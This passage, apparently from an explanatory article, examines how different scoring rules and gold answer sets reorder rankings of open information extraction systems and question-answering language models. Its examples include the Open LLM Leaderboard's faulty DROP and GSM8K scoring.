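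One F1 score in the table, 0.53, differs from the paper's. For the unsplit apple triple under one-to-one alignment, the paper gives a precision of 53.5, a recall of 50.0 and an F1 of 57.1. The precision and F1 seem to be swapped, since a precision of 57.1 and a recall of 50.0 give an F1 of 53.3. The paper says that one-to-one alignment gives the same score to a wrong split and a missed one, and argues that this is too lenient because two incorrect triples are worse than a long correct one. With the corrected figure, the wrong split scores a little higher, which slightly strengthens the objection. The paper leaves open what the right penalty would be.

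OpenIE5 also splits conjunctions, which its predecessor, OpenIE 4, does not do. OpenIE5 trails OpenIE 4 by 3.6 points under CaRB's scorer but leads it under the other three. When Kolluru and colleagues added OpenIE6's splitting component to IMoJIE, IMoJIE's F1 under WiRe57's scorer rose from 36.0 to 39.5.

Many-to-one alignment may not be the whole explanation, because some of CaRB's gold triples also omit parts of a conjunction. *CompactIE* (Fatahi Bayat, Bhutani and Jagadish, 2022) cites a sentence about software that records data "during development, debugging, or analysis", for which CaRB's gold triples include only the analysis. A system that correctly returned a triple for each of the three would lose precision for development and debugging.

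Kolluru and colleagues also checked by hand whether splitting helped. Two of them labelled triples from 100 sentences with conjunctions, without knowing which version of the system had produced each triple, and agreed on 93% of the labels. The version without splitting returned 174 triples, of which 131 were correct, and the full OpenIE6 returned 291, of which 222 were correct. Splitting therefore produced 1.7 times as many correct triples, and about three-quarters of the triples were correct with or without it.

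This supports the three scorers that rank the full OpenIE6 higher, but it probably overstates the benefit. Splitting one correct triple into two correct ones doubles the count without adding information. The sample also contained only sentences in which OpenIE6's own component had found a conjunction, so the gain would be smaller on ordinary text, where many sentences have none.

### CaRB and BenchIE: the long triples lose

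Gashteovski and colleagues tested six extractors on the same 300 sentences under CaRB and BenchIE. The systems' outputs stayed the same, but both the scorer and the gold triples changed. *When to Use What* (2022), a comparison of extractors and benchmarks, left out BenchIE because its metric needs lists of accepted wordings that the other benchmarks don't have.

| System | CaRB F1 | BenchIE F1 |
|---|---|---|
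| M2OIE | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| ClausIE | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| RnnOIE (ROIE) | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| MinIE | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Stanford Open IE | 0.22 | 0.13 |

M2OIE ranks first on CaRB but fourth on BenchIE, where ClausIE and MinIE tie for first. Of the 15 pairs of systems, three are tied on one of the benchmarks, seven keep the same order on both, and five swap places. Kendall's τ-b, which adjusts for ties, divides the difference between same-order and opposite-order pairs by the square root of (pairs not tied on CaRB × pairs not tied on BenchIE). Here it is (7 − 5) ÷ √(14 × 13), or about 0.15, so the two rankings are only weakly related.

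The swaps include some wide margins. M2OIE is 17 points ahead of MinIE on CaRB and 11 points behind it on BenchIE.

Most of the change comes from recall. On precision alone, only three of the 15 pairs swap places, but on recall eight of the 14 untied pairs do. The systems that write the longest triples lose the most recall:

| System | Average length of a triple | CaRB recall | BenchIE recall | Share of recall kept |
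|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnnOIE | 16 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 15% |
| M2OIE | 12.2 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 26% |
| OpenIE6 | 12.2 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 31% |
| ClausIE | 10.9 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 49% |
| MinIE | 7.9 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Stanford Open IE | 7.7 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 55% |

Gashteovski and colleagues report the lengths for RnnOIE and Stanford Open IE in tokens, while Lamarche and Langlais report the others in words, so small differences between the two sets may not mean much. But the overall pattern is clear and expected, since long triples gain recall on CaRB but not on BenchIE.

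Lamarche and Langlais found something similar on BenchIE^FL, where the two best of the seven systems they tested, MinIE and ReVerb, also produced the shortest triples. ReVerb had also risen to second place under exact-match scoring on WiRe57.

Stanford Open IE writes the shortest triples of the six systems but still does badly on both benchmarks, because so many of its triples are wrong. Its precision is only 0.17 on CaRB and 0.11 on BenchIE.

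The neural systems may also have an advantage on CaRB because their developers used it when building them. Kolluru and colleagues, for example, chose the version of OpenIE6 with the best CaRB F1 on the validation sentences. Gashteovski and colleagues argue that neural extractors have overfitted to CaRB, that is, adapted to its style of triple more than to the task.

### The gold triples matter too

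Even the CaRB scores in this comparison depend on how the researchers prepared the data. Gashteovski and colleagues removed triples containing words that aren't in the sentence from both the systems' outputs and CaRB's gold list, because BenchIE doesn't cover them. ClausIE often produces such triples, like (His; has; son). Its CaRB F1 was 0.45 in the twelve-system test, almost 8 points behind OpenIE6, but in this test the two tied at 0.56. The two tests also used different sentences, so the filtering may not explain the whole change.

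The gold list can change a ranking even when the rule is always exact match. Gashteovski and colleagues made three other versions of BenchIE for different uses:

- One joins the three slots into a single string, so the boundaries between them don't matter. This suits summarization, and ClausIE looks like the best choice for it.
- One accepts only triples whose subject and object are clean, complete concepts, as a knowledge graph needs. M2OIE, OpenIE6, RnnOIE and ClausIE all score much lower on this version than on the standard one, and MinIE does best.
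- One accepts only the shortest wordings, with every optional word removed. MinIE leads again, although its score is only half what it was on the standard version.

Stanford Open IE ties for last on the standard version of BenchIE but comes second on the version with the shortest wordings, overtaking ClausIE, OpenIE6 and M2OIE. Both versions use the same matching rule.

### A second set of six systems

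Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared their extractor, CompactIE, with five others on both CaRB and BenchIE. They also asked two graduate students to judge the triples from 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. The students marked whether each triple was correct and whether it was compact, meaning that no slot was longer than ten words, contained a conjunction, or could have been a triple of its own.

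| System | CaRB F1 | BenchIE F1 | Correct triples | Correct and compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMoJIE | 0.465 | 0.186 | 156 of 173 | 83 |
| M2OIE | 0.463 | 0.228 | 151 of 192 | 90 |
| CompactIE | 0.450 | 0.262 | 175 of 231 | 166 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.444 | 0.253 | 210 of 269 | 137 |
| MinIE | 0.416 | 0.337 | 217 of 374 | 171 |
| NestIE | 0.406 | 0.160 | 84 of 171 | 83 |

Nine of the 15 pairs of systems swap places between CaRB and BenchIE, giving a τ of −0.20. IMoJIE falls from first to fifth, and MinIE rises from fifth to first. Only 6 points separate first from last on CaRB, so some of these swaps may not mean much. But MinIE trails IMoJIE by 5 points on CaRB and leads it by 15 on BenchIE.

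For this CaRB test, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also removed gold triples that had a whole clause inside a slot. That should have helped the systems that produce short triples, but IMoJIE and M2OIE still ranked highest.

CompactIE helps separate the effect of length from the effect of using a neural network. It is a neural system like IMoJIE, but its developers trained it on shorter triples, which they made by running IMoJIE on one clause at a time. The slots in its training data averaged 4.6 words, compared with 7.9 in the data used to train earlier neural systems. CompactIE scored lower than IMoJIE and M2OIE on CaRB but higher than the other three neural systems on BenchIE. Slots can also be too short, as the rule-based system NestIE shows. It breaks "2 million people died of AIDS" into (2 million people; died) and a second triple that links the whole first triple to "AIDS". NestIE had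 the shortest slots of any system but came last on both benchmarks.

The students' judgments give some support to both rankings. The order by share of correct triples is IMoJIE, M2OIE, OpenIE6, CompactIE, MinIE and NestIE, which matches CaRB's order except that OpenIE6 and CompactIE are swapped. The order by number of triples both correct and compact is MinIE, CompactIE, OpenIE6 and M2OIE, with IMoJIE and NestIE tied for last, which matches BenchIE's order apart from the tie. IMoJIE's triples were usually true but often long, while MinIE returned more than twice as many triples and over 40% of them were wrong. MinIE's total also includes some facts stated in several ways, which BenchIE would count only once.

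## How can anyone tell which ranking is right?

*DiffIE* tests its extractor under four scorers, and the extractor's rank depends on the scorer. Among the systems listed, it comes fifth on CaRB, second on WiRe57, and first on both BenchIE and the one-to-one version of CaRB. The paper also averages the four F1 scores, and the extractor has the highest average. But the average doesn't show which ranking is right, because it gives all four scorers equal weight whether or not they are equally good.

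To judge a scorer, researchers need something outside it to compare it with. There are three main candidates:

- Human judgment: people decide which outputs match a gold answer, and a good scorer ranks the systems as those decisions do.
- A practical task: a program uses the triples for something, such as answering questions, and a good scorer favors the systems whose triples work best.
- A stated use: someone works out what a particular use requires of a triple, and a good scorer for that use rewards those properties.

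### Deciding every match by hand

Lamarche and Langlais ran the cleanest test, because they changed only the scoring rule. They had judged by hand whether extractions matched facts for seven extractors on 50 sentences, and found about 300 matches among 9,400 extraction-fact pairs. They scored each system from these judgments, then rescored the same output against the same gold answers with three automatic rules.

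They report the agreement as a Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises.

| Scoring rule | Correlation with scores from manual matching |
|---|---|
| WiRe57's token-level rule | 0.219 |
| Exact match with a listed wording | 0.961 |
| BenchIE^FL's extended rule | 0.997 |

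Lamarche and Langlais describe these as correlations between rankings, but they must be correlations between scores. With seven untied systems, the highest possible correlation between two different rankings is 0.964. Scores can correlate more strongly than that even if two closely matched systems swap places.

Exact matching clearly reproduces the manual scores well. The gap between 0.961 and 0.997 is much weaker evidence, because there are only seven systems and the extended rule was tuned to these 50 sentences. The correlation of 0.219 for WiRe57's rule is also imprecise, since with seven systems its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.83.

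The test also suits exact matching better than token-level scoring, which gives partial credit, because each manual decision is a yes or a no. And the guidelines for those decisions require rejecting some true statements. For the sentence "Alex broadcasts a web series Music on a website", the triple (Alex; broadcasts; a web series Music on a website) is rejected because it combines three facts. Its token-level F1 against the gold triple (Alex; broadcasts; a web series) is 0.71. Lamarche and Langlais reasonably consider such triples too noisy for practical use, but a reader asked only whether this one is true would accept it.

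Human judges can also score extractions without gold answers. In *Open Information Extraction on Scientific Text* (2018), crowd workers judged each extraction directly, which avoids the matching problem but can't measure recall. The ranking still depends on what the judges are asked. In the CompactIE study, IMoJIE ranked first for correctness but tied for last when triples also had to be compact.

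### Three practical tasks

Lamarche and Langlais argue that extractions are only useful if they help with some further task, so a benchmark should rank systems as those tasks do. They tried three:

- Question answering from extracted statements: an extractor reads a short passage and gets a point if any of its triples answers a question about it. They used 100 passages.
- Complex questions over a graph: a program called QUEST turns triples from web documents into a graph and searches it for answers. They used 50 questions, with ten documents for each. A question scores 1 if the first answer is correct, 1/2 if the first correct answer is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.
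- Knowledge-base population: an extractor reads more than 7,000 sentences from a dataset called KnowledgeNet and tries to find facts of 15 kinds, such as where someone lives or who founded a company.

| System | Questions from statements | Complex questions | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinIE | 0.270 | 0.095 | 0.396 |
| ReVerb | 0.230 | 0.092 | 0.149 |
| ClausIE | 0.180 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
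| OpenIE6 | 0.170 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| M2OIE | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| IMoJIE | 0.170 | not run | not run |
| CompactIE | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.006 |

IMoJIE was too slow for two of the tasks. Its extractions for the complex questions alone would have taken more than two months.

The next table shows how well each benchmark's scores correlate with these results:

| Benchmark | Questions from statements | Complex questions | Knowledge base |
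|---|---|---|---|
| CaRB | −0.649 | −0.575 | −0.382 |
| WiRe57 | 0.044 | −0.184 | 0.204 |
| BenchIE | 0.616 | 0.305 | 0.631 |
| BenchIE^FL | 0.940 | 0.504 | 0.941 |

Taken at face value, higher CaRB scores go with worse performance in practice. BenchIE^FL scores have the highest correlation with performance on all three tasks, followed by BenchIE, WiRe57 and CaRB. Lamarche and Langlais think the result should hold for most tasks because this order is consistent.

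### How much weight the correlations can bear

With so few systems, even a large correlation can arise by chance. At the usual 5% level, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 with seven systems, or ±0.81 with six, to differ significantly from zero. None of CaRB's three negative correlations reaches these thresholds. Only two of the twelve correlations in the table do, both for BenchIE^FL.

For questions from statements, there is some evidence that BenchIE^FL is a better guide than CaRB. The 95% interval is roughly 0.64 to 0.99 for BenchIE^FL and −0.94 to 0.20 for CaRB, and the two don't overlap. But CaRB's interval includes zero, so this isn't evidence that a high CaRB score predicts worse performance.

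Most of that evidence comes from two systems. MinIE answered 27 of the 100 questions and ReVerb answered 23, while the other five answered between 16 and 18. MinIE and ReVerb also lead on the knowledge base task, where MinIE's score is more than twice ReVerb's and at least six times any other system's. Any benchmark that puts these two well ahead will correlate strongly with both tasks, however it ranks the rest. Across the six systems that ran on both tasks, the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.96, so together they provide little more evidence than one task would.

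These two tasks also use strict matching. The answers to the 100 questions originally came from ClausIE's triples, and Lamarche and Langlais found that many were too long or didn't answer the question. They wrote new answers in BenchIE's format, then used BenchIE^FL's matching rule to decide which triples were correct. They believe this didn't affect the results, since they were only correcting mistakes. But it makes the task very similar to BenchIE^FL, with different sentences and a question attached.

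For the knowledge base, a triple counts if its subject and object are identical to the two names in the gold fact, whatever its relation. One sentence is about a woman who moved to New York and founded a company "along with her husband Jacques", and the gold facts include her place of residence and her spouse. The triple (she; moved to; New York) would count, but so would (she; avoided; New York). A triple with "her husband Jacques" as its object would not count, because the gold answer is "Jacques". Strictness about names makes sense for a knowledge base, where each entry should stand for one person or place, but it also guarantees a low score for any extractor that writes long objects.

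Only the complex questions test a finished product, because QUEST uses the triples to produce an answer. But the systems' scores on this task barely differ, running from 0.087 to 0.095. That range of 0.008 is smaller than the 0.010 a system would gain if the correct answer to one of the 50 questions moved from second place to first.

Even here, the score depends on how the researchers match answers. QUEST's original code groups several names into one answer and gives full credit if any of them is right. When asked which films starred Julia Roberts and Richard Gere, QUEST scored 1 because its first answer included "pretty woman" along with "a year" and "golden globe". Lamarche and Langlais split such groups into separate answers, which moved "pretty woman" to third place and cut the score to 0.33. Under the original rule, the systems' scores were between 0.25 and 0.29.

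### A comparison that left BenchIE out

A year earlier, Pei, Jindal and colleagues had also used QUEST, in *When to Use What*, with different results. They began by reading papers on five uses of open information extraction: question answering, filling in incomplete facts, summarization, discovering patterns of events, and populating knowledge bases. They found that all five uses needed high recall, but only two needed high precision. Four needed inferred relations, whose words aren't in the sentence. BenchIE leaves out almost all inferred relations, so it barely tests an ability that most of these uses need.

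Pei and colleagues excluded BenchIE for a different reason. They wanted to test every dataset with every scorer, but they wrote that BenchIE's scorer works only with BenchIE's gold answers and that no other scorer works with those answers. The first claim is correct, but the second seems too strong, because Lamarche and Langlais later applied WiRe57's rule to the lists in BenchIE^FL.

The comparison covers seven neural extractors, four training sets and five test sets. Averaged over the training and test sets, CaRB's scorer and WiRe57's scorer put the extractors in the same order, so without BenchIE the comparison had little chance of showing which kind of scorer to trust. Training data mattered more than the choice between those two scorers. Extractors trained on a dataset called LSOIE had the highest average F1 on OIE2016's test sentences, 0.57, but the lowest on WiRe57's, 0.26. LSOIE and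 OIE2016 come from related sources and follow the same rules for writing triples, so a benchmark score partly reflects whether a system learned the benchmark's conventions.

For the practical test, Pei and colleagues replaced QUEST's own extractor with three others. The CaRB columns are averages over all the training and test sets:

| System | CaRB F1 | CaRB recall | QUEST score |
|---|---|---|---|
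| OpenIE6, no splitting | 0.503 | 0.531 | 0.111 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.438 | 0.518 | 0.104 |
| M2OIE | 0.552 | 0.501 | 0.094 |

Both versions of OpenIE6 beat M2OIE on QUEST, as predicted from their higher recall. M2OIE had the best F1 but the worst QUEST score. So even with a single scorer, the choice between F1 and recall can reverse a ranking, and here recall predicted the QUEST results better.

With only three systems, though, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in six. The differences are also small. The published percentages fit a set of 150 questions, which would mean that QUEST's first answer was correct for nine questions with each version of OpenIE6 and for eight with M2OIE. QUEST's own rule-based extractor did better than all three, with a score of 0.132.

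Lamarche and Langlais got the opposite order for one of these pairs, with M2OIE at 0.090 and OpenIE6 at 0.087. Either difference could be chance. But the two teams also prepared the triples differently. Long objects are a problem for QUEST because it can only connect facts that use the same name for the same thing, so Pei and colleagues added shorter triples wherever a long slot contained a name. Their example is (Hector Elizondo; was nominated; for a Golden Globe for his role in Pretty Woman), to which they added two more:

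- (Hector Elizondo; was nominated; Golden Globe)
- (Hector Elizondo; was nominated; Pretty Woman)

The second addition is misleading as a statement, but it gives QUEST a useful link between the actor and the film. A strict scorer would reject it and would also reject the original triple as too long. If a developer can repair long triples this easily, an extractor's tendency to produce them matters less than BenchIE suggests.

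### Extractors built on language models

*HippoRAG* (2024) has one of the few comparisons for language models between a scorer's results and performance on a practical task. HippoRAG is a search system that uses a language model to extract triples from documents, joins them into a graph, and uses the graph to find the passages needed to answer a question. The paper scores four extractors with CaRB's rule against 239 gold triples from 20 passages, then measures the share of the needed passages that appear in the top five search results with each extractor.

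| Extractor | CaRB F1 | Passages found, average of three datasets | Passages found, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.1 | 72.9 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 57.6 | 72.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.8 | 67.8 | 51.9 |
| REBEL | 2.9 | 58.4 | 39.6 |

CaRB's order matches the average search results exactly, whereas Lamarche and Langlais found negative correlations. The overall correlation is 0.96, mostly because of REBEL, an older extraction model that produced about half as many triples as GPT-3.5. CaRB scores clearly separated REBEL, which did badly, from the three extractors that worked, but were less reliable for ranking those three. The gold triples came from MuSiQue, one of the three question sets, where the larger Llama model found more passages than GPT-3.5 despite its lower CaRB score.

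HippoRAG may also tolerate differences in wording better than QUEST or a knowledge base. It adds links between names that a language model represents as similar, so two triples can connect even if they name the same thing differently. Removing these links cut the average share of passages found from 72.9% to 70.5%. Giving partial credit for imperfect names suits a system like this better than it suits one that needs identical names. The developers didn't try exact matching, so nobody knows whether it would have predicted the search results better or worse.

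Newer work also checks scores against performance on tasks that use the extracted information. *KGCQual* (2026) introduces a metric that analyzes a sentence's grammar and penalizes an extractor for merging noun phrases, omitting important names or producing too few relations. Its scores correlate significantly with performance on link prediction, the task of guessing missing connections in a knowledge graph. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (2025) builds graphs with three extraction methods, including Stanford's extractor, and compares how well language models answer questions with each graph. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) measures the quality of the triples and the accuracy of the answers separately, so readers can see whether they rise together.

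### Different uses, different winners

Practical tasks disagree about the best extractor partly because they need different things. That is why Gashteovski and colleagues made the three other versions of BenchIE: BenchIE-E requires clean subjects and objects, BenchIE-C joins the slots together, and BenchIE-M accepts only the shortest wordings. Here is how the four versions would treat some ways of stating that a man served as the first prime minister:

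| Output | Standard | BenchIE-E | BenchIE-C | BenchIE-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (He; served as; Prime Minister) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (He; served as; the first Prime Minister) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (He; served; as the first Prime Minister) | yes | no | yes | no |
| (He; served as the; first Prime Minister) | no | no | yes | no |

All four outputs are true, and a summarizer could use any of them, but "as the first Prime Minister" would be a poor label for an entry in a knowledge graph.

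ClausIE and MinIE tie on the standard version, but ClausIE leads on BenchIE-C and MinIE leads on the other two. Every system scores higher on BenchIE-C than on the standard version, and the gain shows how often a system finds the right words but divides them wrongly between slots. MinIE and Stanford Open IE gain very little. The neural systems trail the rule-based ones by much less on BenchIE-C than on BenchIE-E, so misplaced slot boundaries account for many of their errors.

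CaRB looks better for someone who plans to join the slots back together, since they don't need a scorer that checks slot boundaries. It gives ClausIE and MinIE almost the same precision as BenchIE-C does. Gashteovski and colleagues criticize CaRB for this, taking it as evidence that CaRB neglects those boundaries.

Gashteovski and colleagues recommend extractors for each use by reasoning about what the use requires. They did not build a summarizer or a knowledge graph to test these recommendations. The KnowledgeNet results offer a partial check on BenchIE-E. MinIE and ClausIE tie on the standard version, but on BenchIE-E ClausIE's F1 drops sharply and MinIE's hardly changes, which suggests that MinIE should be much better at filling a knowledge base. On KnowledgeNet, MinIE scored 0.396 and ClausIE 0.026.

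## Does the choice of scorer reorder language models too?

Most of the extractors in the benchmark comparisons copy words from the input sentence, so their output stays fairly close to the gold wording. Language models, by contrast, add explanations, change number formats and wrap one-word answers in sentences, some much more than others. A scorer that is sensitive to wording can therefore reorder them for reasons unrelated to whether their answers are correct.

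### Short answers and wordy models

SQuAD, the benchmark that paired exact match with token-level F1, came out before this was a problem. Rajpurkar and colleagues published both scores for four simple systems and for people. To score people, they treated one annotator's answers as the output and the other annotators' answers as gold. The last column below is calculated from the two scores:

| | Exact match | Token-level F1 | Average credit on inexact answers |
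|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.3 | 4.3 | 0.03 |
| Sliding window | 12.5 | 19.7 | 0.08 |
| Sliding window with distance | 13.0 | 20.0 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression | 40.4 | 51.0 | 0.18 |
| People | 77.0 | 86.8 | 0.43 |

Both scoring rules ranked the systems in the same order. The systems with more exact answers generally also came closer to the correct answer on the rest, so partial credit mostly widened their exact-match leads.

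Answers in SQuAD were also short, because a system had to pick a phrase from a passage. When people's answers differed, they differed mostly in whether they included a few nonessential words.

A language model that answers in a full sentence loses credit under both rules. Exact match gives it nothing. Under token-level scoring, suppose the gold answer has *g* tokens and the model's answer contains all of them plus *k* others. Recall is 1 and precision is *g* ÷ (*g* + *k*), so:

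- F1 = 2*g* ÷ (2*g* + *k*)

If the gold answer is "New York" and a model gives it in a twelve-word sentence, F1 is 4/14, or 0.29. A model that answers "New Zealand" gets 0.50.

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which scores 0.40 when the gold answer is "Sweden". That score counts "the" as a token. SQuAD's normalization would remove it and raise the score to 0.50, half the score for "Sweden" alone.

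The same paper measured how much this matters on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations. It tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, with three prompts:

| Prompt | Token-level F1 |
|---|---|
| From the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Asking for terse answers | 52.9 |

The paper attributes the whole 34-point range to wordiness, but some of it could arise because a new prompt can also change which questions a model gets right. Either way, two teams that test the same model with different prompts could easily publish scores that look like those of two very different models.

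### When people graded the answers

The clearest evidence that wordiness can change a ranking comes from Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023). *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* compared twelve systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and answered without searching. The "few-shot" version's prompt included 64 example questions with answers, and the "zero-shot" version's prompt included none.

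Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was correct, using a search engine where necessary and without knowing which system had written it. They disagreed on 13.6% of the 1,490 distinct answers, and a third person settled those. Here are six of the twelve systems:

| System | Exact match | Token-level F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
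| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |

Of the twelve systems, EMDR² ranks first under both exact-match and token-level scoring, and the two versions of InstructGPT rank last. When people grade the answers, few-shot InstructGPT ranks first and zero-shot InstructGPT ties for fourth.

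Switching from exact match to token-level F1 hardly changes the order of the systems. Three of 64 untied pairs swap places, and the systems in each of those three pairs are at most two points apart under either rule. Human grading reverses the exact-match order in 24 of 63 pairs, 17 of which involve InstructGPT.

Kamalloo and colleagues report a Kendall's τ with the human ranking of 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1. Recalculating τ for the ten older systems alone gives 0.66 for exact match and 0.84 for F1. Both rules ranked those systems reasonably well, F1 better than exact match. Adding two systems with a different style of answer lowered both correlations to the reported values.

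InstructGPT's lead over EMDR² is less certain than its rise under human grading. It got 228 of the 301 questions right and EMDR² got 220, so EMDR² could easily have come out ahead on a different sample of questions. But InstructGPT's score more than doubled when people graded it, and sampling error can't explain an increase that large.

The two versions of InstructGPT also show how much answer format can affect an exact-match score. They are the same model, prompted with and without 64 examples. People rated them 4.4 points apart, but their exact-match scores differed by 21.3 points, probably because the examples showed the model how short an answer should be.

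Besides accepting wordy answers, human graders accepted correct answers that were missing from the gold answers, such as one system's answer of "Jicheng" for Beijing's former name. They accepted such answers from every system, and even DPR, which benefited least from human grading, gained 12.9 points. The older systems' scores had also been too low, but by more similar amounts.

Looser string matching corrects much of the problem. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the test on CuratedTREC, an older set of questions whose gold answers are patterns that allow for variations in wording. Matching against these patterns was still too strict, but it gave mostly the same ranking of systems as human judgment. The main exception was the order of the two versions of InstructGPT.

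Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used another loose rule, which accepts a language model's answer if a gold answer appears anywhere in it. They applied it to four language models, kept exact match for an older system called DPR + FiD, and had people grade all five on two benchmarks:

| System | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, people | TriviaQA, string match | TriviaQA, people |
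|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |

The rankings in Wang and colleagues' table diverge very little, although they write that the rankings "diverge significantly". The order on TriviaQA is identical. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT and DPR + FiD swap third and fourth place, the only reversal in 20 pairs across both benchmarks. The scores themselves are 7 to 17 points higher when people grade.

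Human grades can also be disputed. One question asks where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, and the gold answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". ChatGPT answered that they live in the East Side of town, which some readers would accept, but the human grader marked it wrong. The grader accepted Bing Chat's answer, which named the same part of town but also mentioned Tulsa, Oklahoma.

### What newer benchmarks do instead

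Many current benchmarks use another language model to judge whether an answer means the same as the gold answer, though this method has its own problems. They often still use string matching as well. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) accepts every exact match automatically and sends only the remaining answers to a judge model, after finding that judging all the answers gave similar results.

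Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, use shared words to decide which answers to compare. Their 9,045 questions each call for a list of three to ten items, such as the songs by one artist that were nominated for a certain award. The scoring has three steps:

1. A program splits the model's list and the gold list into items.
2. It counts the words that each pair of items shares, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap.
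3. A language model judges each pair as correct or incorrect. Any extra items count as incorrect.

This method may accept "NE Patriots" as a match for "New England Patriots", whereas exact match would reject it. It also needs far fewer judgments than comparing every item with every other. But a model can still lose credit because of a bad pairing. If the gold items are "Netherlands" and "United Kingdom" and a model writes "Holland" and "Britain", no pair shares a word. The program may then pair "Holland" with "United Kingdom" and "Britain" with "Netherlands", and the judge would correctly reject both pairs.

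Another approach is to keep token-level F1 but first remove differences in style. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), which compares memory systems on LoCoMo, shortens every system's answers by the same procedure before scoring them.

Some papers report the old metrics alongside a judge as a check, and their findings often hold under both. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measures how much worse models do when they receive a question in pieces over several turns. In one of its two search set-ups, the average drop was 4.1 points under token-level F1 and 3.8 under a judge. Across combinations of model, dataset and search method, the drops under the two scorers had a correlation of 0.94. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a first-token cue helps a model recall an answer. The cue raised exact match by 9.5 to 25.6 points and F1 by 13.0 to 33.7, and both rose for every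 model.

The choice of scorer matters less in these two papers because they mostly compare a model with itself. If a model is equally wordy in both conditions, the credit it loses for wordiness largely cancels out. It wouldn't cancel out for the three LoCoMo prompts, because changing the prompt also changed the style of the answers.

Exact match still works well for questions with only one acceptable form of answer. *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real estate, scored four models with exact match and with a judge:

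| Model | Exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.826 | 0.823 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.734 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.671 | 0.668 |

No score changed by more than about 0.3 points, and the closest two models are 2.8 points apart, so no two models could have switched places. After examining the judge's mistakes, the paper recommends exact match.

### A leaderboard that rejected right answers

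Scores can also go wrong before any comparison takes place. In November 2023, Hugging Face added the DROP benchmark to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. DROP requires a model to read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate something. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP's version of token-level F1, including some that did well on everything else.

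Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the investigation, traces the low scores to two faults. One was in the normalization. The scorer split each answer into words at spaces but not at line breaks, then rewrote every number in a standard form, so that "10" became "10.0". If a model wrote "10", started a new line and continued with "Passage:", the scorer treated "10" and "Passage:" as one word and left the number unchanged. A later step separated them but didn't rewrite the number, so the model's "10" didn't match the gold answer, "10.0".

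A user independently noticed the same thing in the discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), pointing out that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" to the first question but got no credit because of the text that followed.

The other fault was the rule for ending an answer. The program stopped each model at its first full stop, which caused two different problems:

- A model that was about to write "12.25" had to stop at "12". None of the five models that the investigators studied closely got a single decimal answer right.
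- The prompt contained several example passages with questions and answers. A capable model would copy this format, give the right answer and then start inventing another passage, continuing until it reached a full stop. All those extra words counted against it.

Fixing the normalization alone would have done little for the second group. One answer in the post is the correct "10" followed by seven words of an invented passage about a census. Even if the number were matched properly, the answer's F1 would be only 2/9, or 0.22.

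These faults lowered the scores of some good models more than others. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B scored well below what their other results suggested, while Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B did about as well as expected. When Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break and rescored them, the DROP scores matched the models' scores on other benchmarks well. This match is only indirect evidence, because a new benchmark might reasonably rank models differently from old ones. But the mechanism is clear enough to conclude that the original ranking had little value.

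Rescoring couldn't recover answers that had been cut off at a decimal point. Hugging Face estimated that a proper fix would require rerunning the models on more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of processor time, much of it for DROP, so the company removed DROP from the leaderboard.

A similar fault affected GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the program cut answers off at a colon, which lowered the scores of many wordy models. If a model began with "Here is the solution:", the program would have cut it off before it gave the solution.

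### Rescoring 3,751 models on mathematics

The leaderboard's second version had a different problem. It included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult high-school and university math questions. A model was supposed to end its response with a fixed sentence containing its final answer. The scorer extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the gold answer.

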